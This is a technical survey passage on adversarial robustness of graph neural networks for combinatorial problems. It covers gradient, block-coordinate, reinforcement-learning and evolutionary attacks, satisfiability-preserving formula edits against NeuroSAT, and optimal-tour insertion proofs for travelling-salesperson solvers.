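The loss may be highest when a literal is only partly present, say 40%, even though no real formula contains such a literal and the network was not trained on any. For example, suppose the loss depends on a single entry as $4S(1-S)$. The gradient moves $S$ from 0 to one half, where the loss is 1, but the loss is 0 at both values that correspond to real formulas. Sampling then turns a relaxed attack that looks strong into an edit that does not increase the loss. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt et al., 2021) recommends monitoring the difference between the loss before and after sampling, which it calls the relaxation error.

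Edits can also interact. If the loss is $S_1+S_2-3S_1S_2$, either edit alone raises it from 0 to 1, but both together lower it to −1. The gradient at the start is 1 for each entry, so it doesn't show this conflict. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) tested a two-layer network that classifies papers in the citation network CoraML. For every node, they found several edits whose real effect was the opposite of what the gradient predicted, and several pairs whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects.

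The quantity an attacker wants to change may not have a useful gradient. Accuracy, for example, changes in jumps, so attacks on node classifiers usually maximise the cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. When many nodes share one budget, this wastes edits on nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues counted only correctly classified nodes in the loss, and a simple greedy attack then reduced accuracy by twice as much. The optimality gap causes similar trouble for learned solvers of the travelling salesperson problem. Because gradients do not pass easily through the decoding step that turns ConvTSP's link probabilities into a tour, Geisler and colleagues attacked the probabilities and measured the gap afterwards. Their search may therefore have missed edits that would have produced a larger gap.

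### Block coordinate descent

A gradient search needs a value for every possible edge, including absent ones. The arXiv citation graph has 169,000 nodes. A list of its existing edges takes up 23 megabytes, but a table of all possible edges takes up 115 gigabytes. The formulas used to train NeuroSAT are small enough to avoid this problem, but a formula with a million variables and four million clauses would have 8 trillion possible edges, which would take up 32 terabytes at four bytes each.

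Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues reduced the memory with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which searches a small, changing selection of the possible edges:

1. Choose $b$ possible edges at random, called the block, and set the value of each edit to 0.
2. Take a gradient step and project, using only the edges in the block.
3. Keep the edges with positive values and replace the rest with new random ones. If more than half of the block has positive values, also replace the lowest of these, so that half of the block is new.
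4. After a fixed number of rounds, stop replacing edges, fine-tune the values of those that remain, and sample a set of edits as before.

The extra memory grows with the block size $b$ instead of the number of possible edges, but the search never examines most edits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report a suggested block size of 3 million for the arXiv graph, which has about 14 billion possible edges. Even if every round used an entirely new block, 500 rounds would cover only about a tenth of those edges.

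This is often enough, because many edges do similar damage and an attacker does not need to find a particular one. On the Cora ML citation network, with a budget of 10% of the edges, the dense search lowered the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. The block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running more rounds partly made up for a small block. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block until it has used up the budget.

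Geisler and colleagues suggest the block method for learned solvers of the maximum independent set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. A formula can be translated into this problem, but the resulting graph quickly becomes very large.

### Relaxing graph transformers

Some networks do not accept fractional edges. Graph transformers let every node exchange information with every other node, whether or not an edge joins them, and weight these exchanges by a learned score called attention. They get part of their information about the edges from positional encodings, numbers that describe where a node lies in the graph. Many of these encodings are defined only for whole edges. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced such components with continuous versions in five transformer designs. They required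 each replacement to give the original output on every real graph, vary continuously between real graphs, and add little computation.

Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector $z_d$ for a node of degree $d$. If fractional edges give a node a degree of 3.4, the relaxed version uses $0.6\,z_3+0.4\,z_4$. Graphormer also adjusts the attention between two nodes based on the number of steps between them. Foth and colleagues give an edge of value $a$ the length $1/a$, so an edge of value 0.1 counts as ten steps and rarely creates a shortcut. They interpolate between the adjustments for the two nearest whole distances.

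The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) uses separate attention rules for connected and unconnected pairs of nodes. The relaxed version applies both rules to every pair and adds $\ln p$ to each rule's attention score, where $p$ is the probability that the rule applies to the pair. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so this multiplies the weight by $p$ before normalization, and a pair with $p=0$ gets zero weight under that rule.

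SAN's positional encodings are harder to relax. They use eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges and degrees. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and its gradient becomes unstable when two eigenvalues are close together. Foth and colleagues therefore estimate the change in each eigenvector with a first-order approximation. The GRIT transformer needs almost no modification because it encodes positions as random-walk probabilities, which already vary continuously with the edges.

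The quality of the relaxation affected the strength of the attack. On Reddit Threads, a collection of discussion graphs, the attacks tailored to each transformer were much stronger than the alternatives, except on SAN. Edits computed against an ordinary GCN damaged SAN's performance more than edits computed against SAN itself. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may have added noise to the gradient, or that the relaxed loss may have been harder to optimise.

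### Search without gradients

An attacker can avoid relaxation by editing the instance, running the solver and measuring the result. This also works for classical solvers, which have no gradient. Lu and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their attacker makes up to $K$ edits one after another:

- The state is the current instance $Q^k$, after $k$ edits.
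- An action changes one edge. The attacker chooses one end of the edge and then, given that choice, the other end. On a map of 100 cities with one-way distances, this replaces a single choice among 9,900 edges with a choice among 100 cities and another among 99.
- The reward is the resulting increase in the cost of the solver's solution:

$$r_k=c\big(f(Q^{k+1}),Q^{k+1}\big)-c\big(f(Q^k),Q^k\big)$$

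Here $f(Q)$ is the solver's solution to instance $Q$, and $c$ is its cost. Over a whole attack, the intermediate costs cancel, so the rewards sum to the final cost minus the original cost. An edit that does no immediate damage can therefore still raise the total reward if it enables a more harmful edit later. The attacker is itself a graph neural network, which outputs probabilities for the next action and a prediction of the total remaining reward. Lu and colleagues also exclude edits that are unlikely to help the attack. On travelling salesperson instances, where an edit halves a distance, the attacker cannot choose a link in the solver's current tour.

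After training, the attacker uses beam search. In each round, it applies the most probable edits to each of the $B$ instances it has kept, runs the solver on all the results, and keeps the $B$ most damaging ones, meaning those with the highest costs. Lu and colleagues also tested a version without training that tries $M$ random edits on each of the $B$ instances. Over $K$ rounds, this version takes about $BMK$ runs of the solver.

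Their third method, simulated annealing, follows a single instance but sometimes accepts an edit that makes the attack weaker. Under the usual rule, it accepts such an edit with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is the drop in the objective and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If $d=2$, the probability is 37% at $T=2$ but only 2% at $T=0.5$. Early on, the search can move away from a set of edits that no single further edit would improve, and later it settles on the best edits nearby.

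### Evolutionary search

EvA, the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps a population of 1,024 candidates, each a list of as many edges to flip as the budget allows. It scores each candidate by the network's accuracy on the altered graph, without a smooth substitute. To choose a parent, EvA draws two candidates at random and takes the more harmful one. It then combines two parents by cutting their lists at random points and joining the pieces. For example, if the edges are numbered, cutting (3, 17, 42, 58) and (5, 20, 23, 91) in the middle can produce (3, 17, 23, 91). Finally, EvA replaces about 1% of the entries with random edges, each touching a node that the attack has not yet caused the network to misclassify.

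The table compares EvA with PR-BCD on a GCN that classified 81.1% of CoraML nodes correctly before the attack.

| Budget (share of edges at the attacked nodes) | Accuracy after PR-BCD | Accuracy after EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA reduces accuracy by an additional 11% or so on average compared with the best previous attack, but it needs far more computation. It normally runs for 500 generations and evaluates the network on about 512,000 edited graphs, whereas PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps. A graphics processor can evaluate a whole population at once, and on the PubMed citation network the two attacks performed similarly when both had less than a minute. EvA kept improving with more time and memory, but PR-BCD hardly did. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that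 an outsider who must send every query to someone else's system may not be able to make half a million of them.

Much of EvA's advantage comes from scoring candidates by accuracy. An earlier genetic attack, which scored them by cross-entropy, left the GCN with 78.9% accuracy at a 5% budget. Changing only the score to accuracy lowered this to 54.0%. The benefit depends on attacking many nodes at once, because accuracy on a single node is either 0 or 1, so every failed candidate gets the same score and the score can't guide the search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore use a smooth margin loss for single nodes. NeuroSAT gives one yes-or-no answer per formula, so an evolutionary attack on it would face the same problem. EvA still did better than PR-BCD on single nodes when allowed up to ten edits per node. It failed to change the prediction at only two CoraML nodes, while PR-BCD failed at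 16. With a budget of one edit, PR-BCD did better.

In formulas, combining two sound edits can produce an unsound one. Suppose a known assignment makes exactly two literals in a clause true. One parent may delete the first literal and the other parent the second, and each edited clause still contains a true literal. A child that inherits both deletions has a clause that the assignment no longer satisfies. An evolutionary attack on formulas would have to repair or reject such children. EvA makes a similar repair when it limits how much a node's degree may grow. It removes edges that break the limit and favours edges that occur often in the population.

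### Weak searches and random baselines

If an attack fails on an instance, either no harmful edit exists or the search missed one. The adversarial accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst allowed edits. On CoraML with a 10% budget, the GCN's accuracy is 58.5% under PR-BCD but 42.0% under EvA, so its accuracy under the worst edits is at most 42.0%. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that earlier evaluations of defences against edge edits were overly optimistic, and tested each defence with attacks adapted to it.

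Stopping a search too early also makes a model look more robust than it is. When Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT on satisfiable formulas, a single gradient step lowered accuracy from 79% to 26%. But when they deleted literals from unsatisfiable formulas, the attack kept getting stronger for about 200 steps, so a test that stopped after ten steps would have overestimated NeuroSAT's robustness on those formulas.

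An attack also needs a control, because a network may fail even when the edits weren't carefully chosen. The simplest control is to make the same number of edits at random. On NeuroSAT's satisfiable formulas, one random set of edits lowered accuracy only to 74%, so most of the attack's damage came from which edits were chosen, not how many.

A stricter control gives random search many attempts and keeps the best. Geisler and colleagues counted how many random sets of edits it took, on average, to reach the loss that their gradient attack achieved:

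| Attack | Budget 1% | Budget 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting literals in satisfiable formulas | 1,257 | 9,532 |
| Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas | 749 | 4,854 |

Each search stopped at 20,000 samples, so the true averages may be higher. The gradient attack evaluates 520 formulas, but it also makes 500 backward passes, each of which typically takes about twice as much computation as an evaluation, so the total is equivalent to about 1,500 evaluations. By this estimate, random search takes no more computation than the gradient attack at a 1% budget, and the gradient attack saves computation only at the larger budget.

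Foth and colleagues gave random search as many network evaluations as their gradient attacks. Random search never worked well on Reddit Threads, which suggests that the gradients carried useful information. But even a single random set of edits was effective on CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which the network must assign nodes to six clusters and only one node per cluster has a label. Foth and colleagues attribute this to the data, since disturbing the few labelled nodes removes information that any network would need.

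For optimisation problems, random edits also show how the edits themselves affect the objective value. Lu and colleagues tested MatNet, a learned solver for travelling salesperson instances in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance back. With 100 cities, halving randomly chosen distances made its tours 0.3% shorter on average, as one would expect when some distances shrink. Keeping the most harmful of many random attempts made them 1.4% longer, simulated annealing 1.8% and the trained attacker 2.0%. Repeated random attempts therefore account for most of the increase, and the trained attacker added comparatively little.

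## Changing a Boolean formula without changing whether it can be satisfied

Attacking a network that predicts satisfiability requires edits that provably keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable, or an unsatisfiable one unsatisfiable. Geisler and colleagues proved that three kinds of edit do this and used them to attack NeuroSAT. Classical solvers have long simplified formulas with other edits, which preserve the answer even when it is unknown.

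### Three senses of "the same formula"

Two formulas are equal up to renaming if we can turn one into the other by reordering the clauses, renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout. For example, $(v_1)\land(v_2\lor v_3)$ becomes $(\neg v_2)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$ if $\neg v_2$ replaces $v_1$ and $v_1$ replaces $v_2$. A literal-clause graph with negation edges determines a formula up to renaming, so we can check whether two formulas are equal up to renaming by checking whether their graphs have the same structure. A proposed renaming is easy to verify, and existing programs quickly find one for most graphs that arise in practice. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm whose running time is only slightly worse than polynomial even on the hardest graphs.

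Logical equivalence is harder to check. The formulas $(v_1)\land(v_1\lor v_2)$ and $(v_1)$ are logically equivalent, although neither is a renaming of the other. One assignment on which two formulas disagree proves that they are not equivalent, but proving equivalence requires ruling out every such assignment. A formula is equivalent to the contradiction $(v_1)\land(\neg v_1)$ exactly when it is unsatisfiable, so a fast test for equivalence would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

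Equisatisfiability is the loosest of the three relations, but it is no easier to check. A formula is equisatisfiable with $(v_1)$ exactly when it is satisfiable, so a test for equisatisfiability would also solve the satisfiability problem. Even a negative result generally has no easy witness, because it requires a proof that one of the two formulas is unsatisfiable.

An attack on a network that predicts satisfiability only has to keep the formula equisatisfiable, meaning that the edited formula can be satisfied exactly when the original can. Testing this is difficult, but attackers can avoid the test by using edits whose effect on satisfiability they have already proved.

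### Three edits that preserve the answer

An attacker who knows one satisfying assignment of a formula can add and delete literals as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. The formula stays satisfiable because the assignment still makes every clause true.

Consider the formula

$$(v_1\lor v_2)\land(\neg v_1\lor v_3)\land(\neg v_2\lor\neg v_3)$$

and write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that 101 means that $v_1$ and $v_3$ are true and $v_2$ is false. The formula has two satisfying assignments, 101 and 010. Suppose the attacker knows 101. Under it, the only true literals are $v_1$ in the first clause, $v_3$ in the second and $\neg v_2$ in the third. The attacker must keep these three and may change anything else.

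| Edit | Satisfying assignments |
|---|---|
| None | 101, 010 |
| Delete $v_2$ from the first clause | 101 |
| Add $\neg v_2$ to the second clause | 101, 010, 100 |
| Both | 101, 100 |

The formula stays satisfiable each time, but the set of satisfying assignments changes. Deleting a literal removes every satisfying assignment under which it was the only true literal in its clause. Adding a literal to a clause adds every assignment that makes the literal true and previously violated only that clause. If no clause may mention the same variable twice, as Geisler and colleagues assume, the rule allows nine single edits to this formula. Each of the three deletions removes 010 from the set, and each of the six additions adds one new assignment. A network that outputs an assignment may therefore have to change its output after such an edit, although the known assignment remains a correct answer.

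The rule also forbids some harmless edits. Deleting $v_3$ from the second clause leaves only $\neg v_1$, which is false under 101, but 010 still satisfies the formula. An attacker who had started from 010 could have made this deletion. However, using different assignments to justify different deletions is unsafe. If the attacker deletes $v_2$ from the first clause because the clause stays true under 101, and $v_3$ from the second because that clause stays true under 010, the formula contains $(v_1)\land(\neg v_1)$ and is unsatisfiable.

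For an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may delete any literals as long as no clause becomes empty. Suppose that some assignment satisfied the edited formula. It would make a literal true in every remaining clause, and the original clauses contain all of those literals, so it would satisfy the original formula too. This is impossible. An example is

$$(v_1\lor v_2)\land(v_1\lor\neg v_2)\land(\neg v_1)\land(v_2\lor v_3)$$

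The third clause requires $v_1$ to be false, and the first two then require $v_2$ to be both true and false. Deleting $v_2$ from the first clause leaves $(v_1)$, which contradicts the third clause directly.

The ban on empty clauses is needed only because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as if it were absent. Emptying the third clause would then make the example satisfiable, with all three variables true. Logicians usually count an empty clause as false, since it contains no true literal, and under that convention emptying a clause would be safe. Because the rule forbids empty clauses, it is sound under either convention.

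The third edit also applies to unsatisfiable formulas. The attacker may add, remove or alter clauses as long as some unsatisfiable subset of the clauses stays intact. The whole formula then remains unsatisfiable, because any assignment that satisfied it would also have to satisfy this subset. In the example, the first three clauses are already unsatisfiable, so the attacker may delete the fourth, replace it with $(\neg v_3\lor v_4)$, or add any number of new clauses. Finding a small unsatisfiable subset can be hard, so Geisler and colleagues kept all the original clauses in their experiments and only added new ones.

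They also mention an edit that changes the answer in a known way. Appending a set of clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself, such as $(v_1)\land(\neg v_1)$, makes any formula unsatisfiable. This edit could expose over-robustness, but their attacks do not use it.

### Steps that need no known answer

To use any of these three edits, an attacker must know whether the formula is satisfiable, and for satisfiable formulas they also need a witness. Classical solvers simplify formulas without this information. Many of their techniques build on resolution, which combines two clauses that contain a literal and its negation:

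$$\frac{\ell\lor A \qquad \neg\ell\lor B}{A\lor B}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the remaining literals of the two clauses. If $\ell$ is true, the second clause needs a true literal in $B$, and if $\ell$ is false, the first needs one in $A$. Every assignment that satisfies both clauses therefore satisfies the new clause, called the resolvent. In the satisfiable example above, the first two clauses give the resolvent $v_2\lor v_3$. Adding it leaves the satisfying assignments 101 and 010 unchanged.

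Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022), in *Augment with Care*, list several steps that preserve satisfiability. Some of them also preserve logical equivalence.

| Step | What it does | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Adds a resolvent of two clauses | Logical equivalence |
| Subsumption | Deletes a clause that contains all the literals of another clause | Logical equivalence |
| Unit propagation | If a clause consists of a single literal, deletes all clauses with that literal and removes its negation from the others | Satisfiability |
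| Pure-literal elimination | If a variable occurs only with or only without negation, deletes all clauses that contain it | Satisfiability |
| Variable elimination | Replaces all clauses that contain a variable with their resolvents on it | Satisfiability |

The last three steps remove a variable, so the new formula no longer restricts that variable's value. Eliminating $v_1$ from the satisfiable example leaves $(v_2\lor v_3)\land(\neg v_2\lor\neg v_3)$, which still requires $v_2$ and $v_3$ to have opposite values but allows either value for $v_1$.

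Duan and colleagues used resolution, subsumption, variable elimination and the reverse of unit propagation to train networks on unlabelled formulas. Their method, contrastive learning, gives the network two edited versions of each formula and trains it to represent them by similar lists of numbers, and versions of different formulas by dissimilar ones. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output, using only 100 labelled formulas. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with edits common in graph learning, such as dropping clauses or adding and removing literals at random, which may change whether the formula can be satisfied. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with the best pair of edits of each kind.

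| Formulas | Edits that preserve satisfiability | Random graph edits |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT's training pairs, 10 variables | 95.1% | 54.4% |
| Random with three literals per clause, 10 variables | 93.3% | 59.1% |
| Imitation industrial (Double Power), 20 variables | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Imitation industrial (Popularity Similarity), 20 variables | 96.9% | 65.5% |

When Duan and colleagues added the same number of random clauses instead of resolvents, accuracy fell from 85–97% to 53–69%, so the larger formulas that resolution produces do not alone explain the gap. They also checked that resolution was not partly solving the formulas. It added only 10–20% more clauses, and a classical solver needed about as many decisions after the edits as before. The results suggest that random edits not proven to preserve satisfiability change it often enough to ruin the training signal, at least for formulas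 this small.

A network can nonetheless learn to depend on clauses that add no information. Modern solvers derive new clauses as they search, each implied by the original formula. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained NeuroSAT on formulas with these learned clauses added, about 16 for every 100 original ones. On random formulas with three literals per clause, the network was 99.9% accurate with the learned clauses and 50.0% accurate, no better than chance, without them. On formulas that encode graph-colouring problems, the figures were 94.4% and 57.4%.

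The two versions of each formula are logically equivalent, so the network was responding to how the formula was written. Fu and colleagues suggest that the added clauses may have changed the graph's structure too much. The network may also have learned to recognise traces of a proof, because the clauses a solver learns from an unsatisfiable formula lead towards a contradiction.

### The attack on NeuroSAT

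Geisler and colleagues published their attack in 2022. They generated 60,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables using NeuroSAT's original method and trained the network on 50,000 of them for 60 epochs. They tested it on new formulas of the same size and on formulas with 50 to 100 variables, for which they increased the message-passing rounds from 26 to 64. The attacks used the gradient search described earlier, with the same budgets, which allow changes to 5% of the literal occurrences in existing clauses. For each unsatisfiable formula, they chose at random whether to delete literals or append clauses.

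| Test formulas | Unedited | Random sound edits | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Half of the formulas were satisfiable, so a network that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 50%. Under attack, NeuroSAT did no better than this on the smaller formulas and worse on the larger ones.

The attack mainly reduced accuracy on satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT recognised 79% of the smaller ones before the attack and fewer than 20% after it. Even a budget of 0.2% of the literal occurrences brought this below half. A formula with 40 variables has roughly a thousand literal occurrences, so 0.2% is about two edits. Random edits had almost no effect at budgets this small.

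In one case, the attacked formula had only four variables, so checking all 16 assignments would have solved it. NeuroSAT's confidence that the formula was satisfiable fell from 100% for the original to 0.59% after the attack.

NeuroSAT withstood the attack better on unsatisfiable formulas. Deleting literals made it answer incorrectly about 30% of the time on the smaller formulas. On the larger ones, the attacks lowered its accuracy to only slightly below 50%.

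### Why satisfiable formulas are easier to attack

Geisler and colleagues relate this difference to Selsam and colleagues' suggestion that NeuroSAT predicts "unsatisfiable" by default until it finds a satisfying assignment. To fool it on a satisfiable formula, an attacker only has to make the search fail. On an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker must make the network behave as if it had found an assignment that does not exist. NeuroSAT's votes during a run fit this account. On unedited satisfiable formulas, it typically settled on a prediction after about 15 rounds. After the attack, it rarely reached the correct prediction, and when it did, it took longer.

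The permitted edits also make satisfiable formulas easier to attack than unsatisfiable ones. In a satisfiable formula, the attacker can delete literals that other satisfying assignments rely on, leaving the network fewer solutions to find. In an unsatisfiable formula, deleting literals only tightens the constraints, and appending clauses leaves the original contradiction in place.

Geisler and colleagues also timed two classical solvers on 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables, before and after each attack. Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas made MiniSat about seven times faster and Glucose about six times faster. Appending clauses made both more than twice as fast. On satisfiable formulas, MiniSat took 41% longer after the attack and Glucose 6% longer. The times for individual formulas varied widely, and most averages were below a fifth of a millisecond, so small differences mean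 little.

These times suggest that NeuroSAT's errors on unsatisfiable formulas, though less common, are harder to excuse. The edits made the contradiction easier for classical solvers to find, but they caused NeuroSAT to wrongly predict "satisfiable". A solver that gave that answer only after finding and checking a satisfying assignment would never make this mistake.

The training data may help explain this. Because the two formulas in a training pair differ in only one literal of the last clause, some assignment satisfies every other clause of the unsatisfiable formula. For a formula with 200 clauses, the network must distinguish an assignment that satisfies all 200 from one that satisfies 199. Its output is an average of votes, so a small change to the votes may be enough to reverse it.

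On satisfiable formulas, the edits made MiniSat 41% slower, so some of NeuroSAT's errors could be due to the formulas becoming harder. But MiniSat still solved them, whereas NeuroSAT's accuracy fell from 79% to below 20%. Random edits within the same budget had little effect on NeuroSAT's accuracy.

Geisler and colleagues suspect that the training data cover only an easier part of the problem or contain spurious features, which predict the answer in those data but not in general. They also consider it possible that the network is unable to represent a better method. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia, 2025) gives a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that no standard message-passing network can tell apart, but an attack can succeed without producing such a pair.

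### What efficiently generated data leave out

The suspicion about the training data is based on a theorem. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) studies samplers, randomised programs that output problem instances with their correct answers. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time and complete if it can produce every instance. For example, a sampler can choose a random assignment and then add only random clauses that this assignment satisfies, so the formula is always satisfiable and doesn't need a solver to label it.

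Yehuda and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler for satisfiability is complete unless NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every no answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses the sampler's own random choices as a witness:

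1. Suppose an efficient sampler outputs a formula with the label "unsatisfiable". Record the random bits that it used.
2. Anyone can run the sampler again with the same bits. In polynomial time, it outputs the same formula and the same label.
3. The sampler's labels are always correct, so these bits are a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.
4. If the sampler could produce every unsatisfiable formula, every such formula would have a proof of this kind, and NP would equal coNP.

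The same reasoning applies to satisfiable formulas, so every formula the sampler can produce has a short proof that it is satisfiable or that it is not. Classifying these formulas is therefore in both NP and coNP, which makes it strictly easier than general satisfiability unless the two classes are equal. A network could learn to classify them perfectly and still be unable to solve satisfiability in general.

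Yehuda and colleagues illustrated the practical risk with another NP-complete problem, deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver, then made 99 altered copies of each using steps that preserve the answer. A network trained on such data was 94.2% accurate on new pairs made the same way, but much less accurate on two test sets that the exact solver had labelled directly.

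The theorem does not cover what a network could learn from better data, and the easier problem may still be hard. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring whole numbers, and the yes-or-no version of that problem also belongs to both NP and coNP.

The theorem also does not apply directly to NeuroSAT, because its data generator runs an exact solver after adding each clause and so is not an efficient sampler. Geisler and colleagues extend the argument by noting that a sufficiently sparse sample could also have come from an efficient generator. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that NeuroSAT's training data are easier than the full problem.

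Adversarial attacks, which Geisler and colleagues present as a way to reach formulas that a data generator misses, cannot fully solve the problem either. An efficient sampler followed by a polynomial-time attack is itself an efficient sampler, so by the same theorem the combination also misses some formulas. Attacks can still find errors that ordinary test sets do not reveal.

### What the networks learn

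Later work suggests that these networks learn more than superficial patterns. Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude that the networks behave like approximate solvers for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A random assignment violates about 21 of the 228 clauses in an average test formula with 40 variables. The best network design they compared violated an average of 0.81. Half of the formulas were unsatisfiable, so even a perfect solver would average at least 0.5.

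The number of violated clauses fell quickly in the first few rounds and then more slowly, as in typical step-by-step optimisation. Meanwhile, the variables' states started random and gradually separated into two clusters, which often matched the true and false variables of the best assignment. This also happened in networks trained only to answer yes or no. Mojžíšek and colleagues compare the process to a classical approximation method that represents each variable by a vector, adjusts the vectors to satisfy more clauses, and then rounds each one to true or false. The networks sometimes got stuck, and different random starting states could lead to different results.

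This kind of method should carry over at least partly to larger formulas. The table shows the percentage of satisfiable formulas for which two networks found a satisfying assignment within 100 rounds.

| Variables in the test formulas | Trained on up to 40 variables | Trained on up to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

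The network trained on smaller formulas solved almost half of the formulas with 100 variables, far more than it could have solved by guessing assignments. At 400 variables it almost always failed. The other network solved more than a third of the formulas four times as large as any in its training data. Oddly, it did better at 200 variables than at 100. All these formulas were random, so the results do not show whether the method works on formulas with a different structure.

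Fu and colleagues tested this with formulas that encode questions about graphs, such as whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that are all connected to one another. They trained GIN, another message-passing network, on NeuroSAT's type of random formula. It was 88–94% accurate on random formulas with three literals per clause, but only 49–57% accurate on the formulas about connected nodes and 48–60% on those about graph colouring, where guessing would give 50%. NeuroSAT was also less accurate on larger formulas. After training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, it was about 95% accurate on new ones of that size but only 54–59% accurate on those with 100 to 200.

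Random formulas can also be hard when they have almost too many clauses to be satisfiable. With three literals per clause, large random formulas are almost always satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost always unsatisfiable above it. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the number of clauses per variable at which each solver stops finding solutions to large formulas. The best classical method, a form of local search, reached 4.2. NeuroSAT reached 3.8, and QuerySAT, a later network that extends NeuroSAT's design, reached 4.1. With four literals per clause, where the threshold is 9.93, local search reached 9.8, QuerySAT 9.1 and NeuroSAT at most about 8.1.

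These results are consistent with a network that has learned a real but limited search method, which works best on random formulas similar in size to its training data. The method can still be fragile, even if it is accurate on larger random formulas, because that accuracy measures typical performance and an attacker looks for the few edits that make the search fail.

The studies by Mojžíšek, Fu and Skenderi and their colleagues measure accuracy on fixed sets of formulas, not on formulas edited to make a particular network fail, so they don't show whether the edits that made NeuroSAT fail would also work against newer solvers such as QuerySAT. Attacking a network that outputs an assignment would also help explain the failures, because one can count the clauses that the assignment violates. One or two violated clauses would suggest that the network's search still works but stops just short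 of a solution, while dozens would suggest that the edits disrupted the search itself.

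## Changing an optimisation problem while keeping track of the best solution

The edits used against NeuroSAT never change whether a formula is satisfiable, but almost any edit to an optimisation problem changes how good the best solution is. A travelling salesman solver that returns a longer tour after an edit has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Some researchers use only edits for which they can work out the new best solution, or only edits that cannot make the best solution worse. Others allow any edit and compare the solver with a strong conventional one.

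### Inserting a city into an optimal tour

Geisler and colleagues attack travelling salesperson solvers by adding cities to a map. A new city can change the order in which the best tour visits the old ones. They prove a condition under which the order stays the same, so the new best tour is the old one with a detour to the new city.

Let $d(A,B)$ be the distance between cities $A$ and $B$, the same in both directions. Replacing the direct link between them with a detour through a new city $Z$ adds

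$$\delta_Z(A,B)=d(A,Z)+d(Z,B)-d(A,B)$$

to the length of a tour. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on an optimal tour of the old map. The condition is that the detour costs less between $P$ and $Q$ than between any other two cities:

$$\delta_Z(P,Q)<\delta_Z(A,B)\quad\text{for every other pair } A,B$$

If this condition holds, inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives an optimal tour of the new map. The condition has to cover all pairs of cities, including those not adjacent on the old tour, because the best new tour might use links that the old one did not.

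The proof is by contradiction. Let $L$ be the length of the old optimal tour, so the tour with $Z$ inserted has length $L+\delta_Z(P,Q)$. Suppose some other tour $T$ of the new map is shorter.

1. On $T$, the new city $Z$ lies between two cities $A$ and $B$. Remove $Z$ and link $A$ directly to $B$. This gives a tour of the old map that is shorter than $T$ by $\delta_Z(A,B)$.
2. Since $T$ is shorter than $L+\delta_Z(P,Q)$, this tour of the old map is shorter than $L+\delta_Z(P,Q)-\delta_Z(A,B)$.
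3. By the condition, $\delta_Z(P,Q)$ is at most $\delta_Z(A,B)$, with equality only if $A$ and $B$ are $P$ and $Q$ themselves. The tour is therefore shorter than $L$.
4. No tour of the old map is shorter than $L$, so $T$ cannot exist.

The proof uses no geometry, so it also works for road distances or travel times. Given an optimal tour of the original map, the attacker only has to compare the size of the detour for every pair of cities (4,950 pairs on a map with 100 cities). The attacker can also add several cities one after another, as long as each check includes the cities already added. Each insertion leaves the attacker with an optimal tour, so the same proof applies to the next one.

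### Three positions on a square

Four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the bottom side runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The best tour follows the sides and has length 4. The table shows how much a detour to $Z$ from each link would add to the tour's length, for three positions of $Z$.

| Link replaced by the detour | $Z$ at (0.5, −0.05) | $Z$ at (0.5, 0.4) | $Z$ at (0.5, 0.5) |
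|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom side | 0.005 | 0.281 | 0.414 |
| Left or right side | 0.665 | 0.421 | 0.414 |
| Top side | 1.326 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Either diagonal | 0.251 | 0.007 | 0 |

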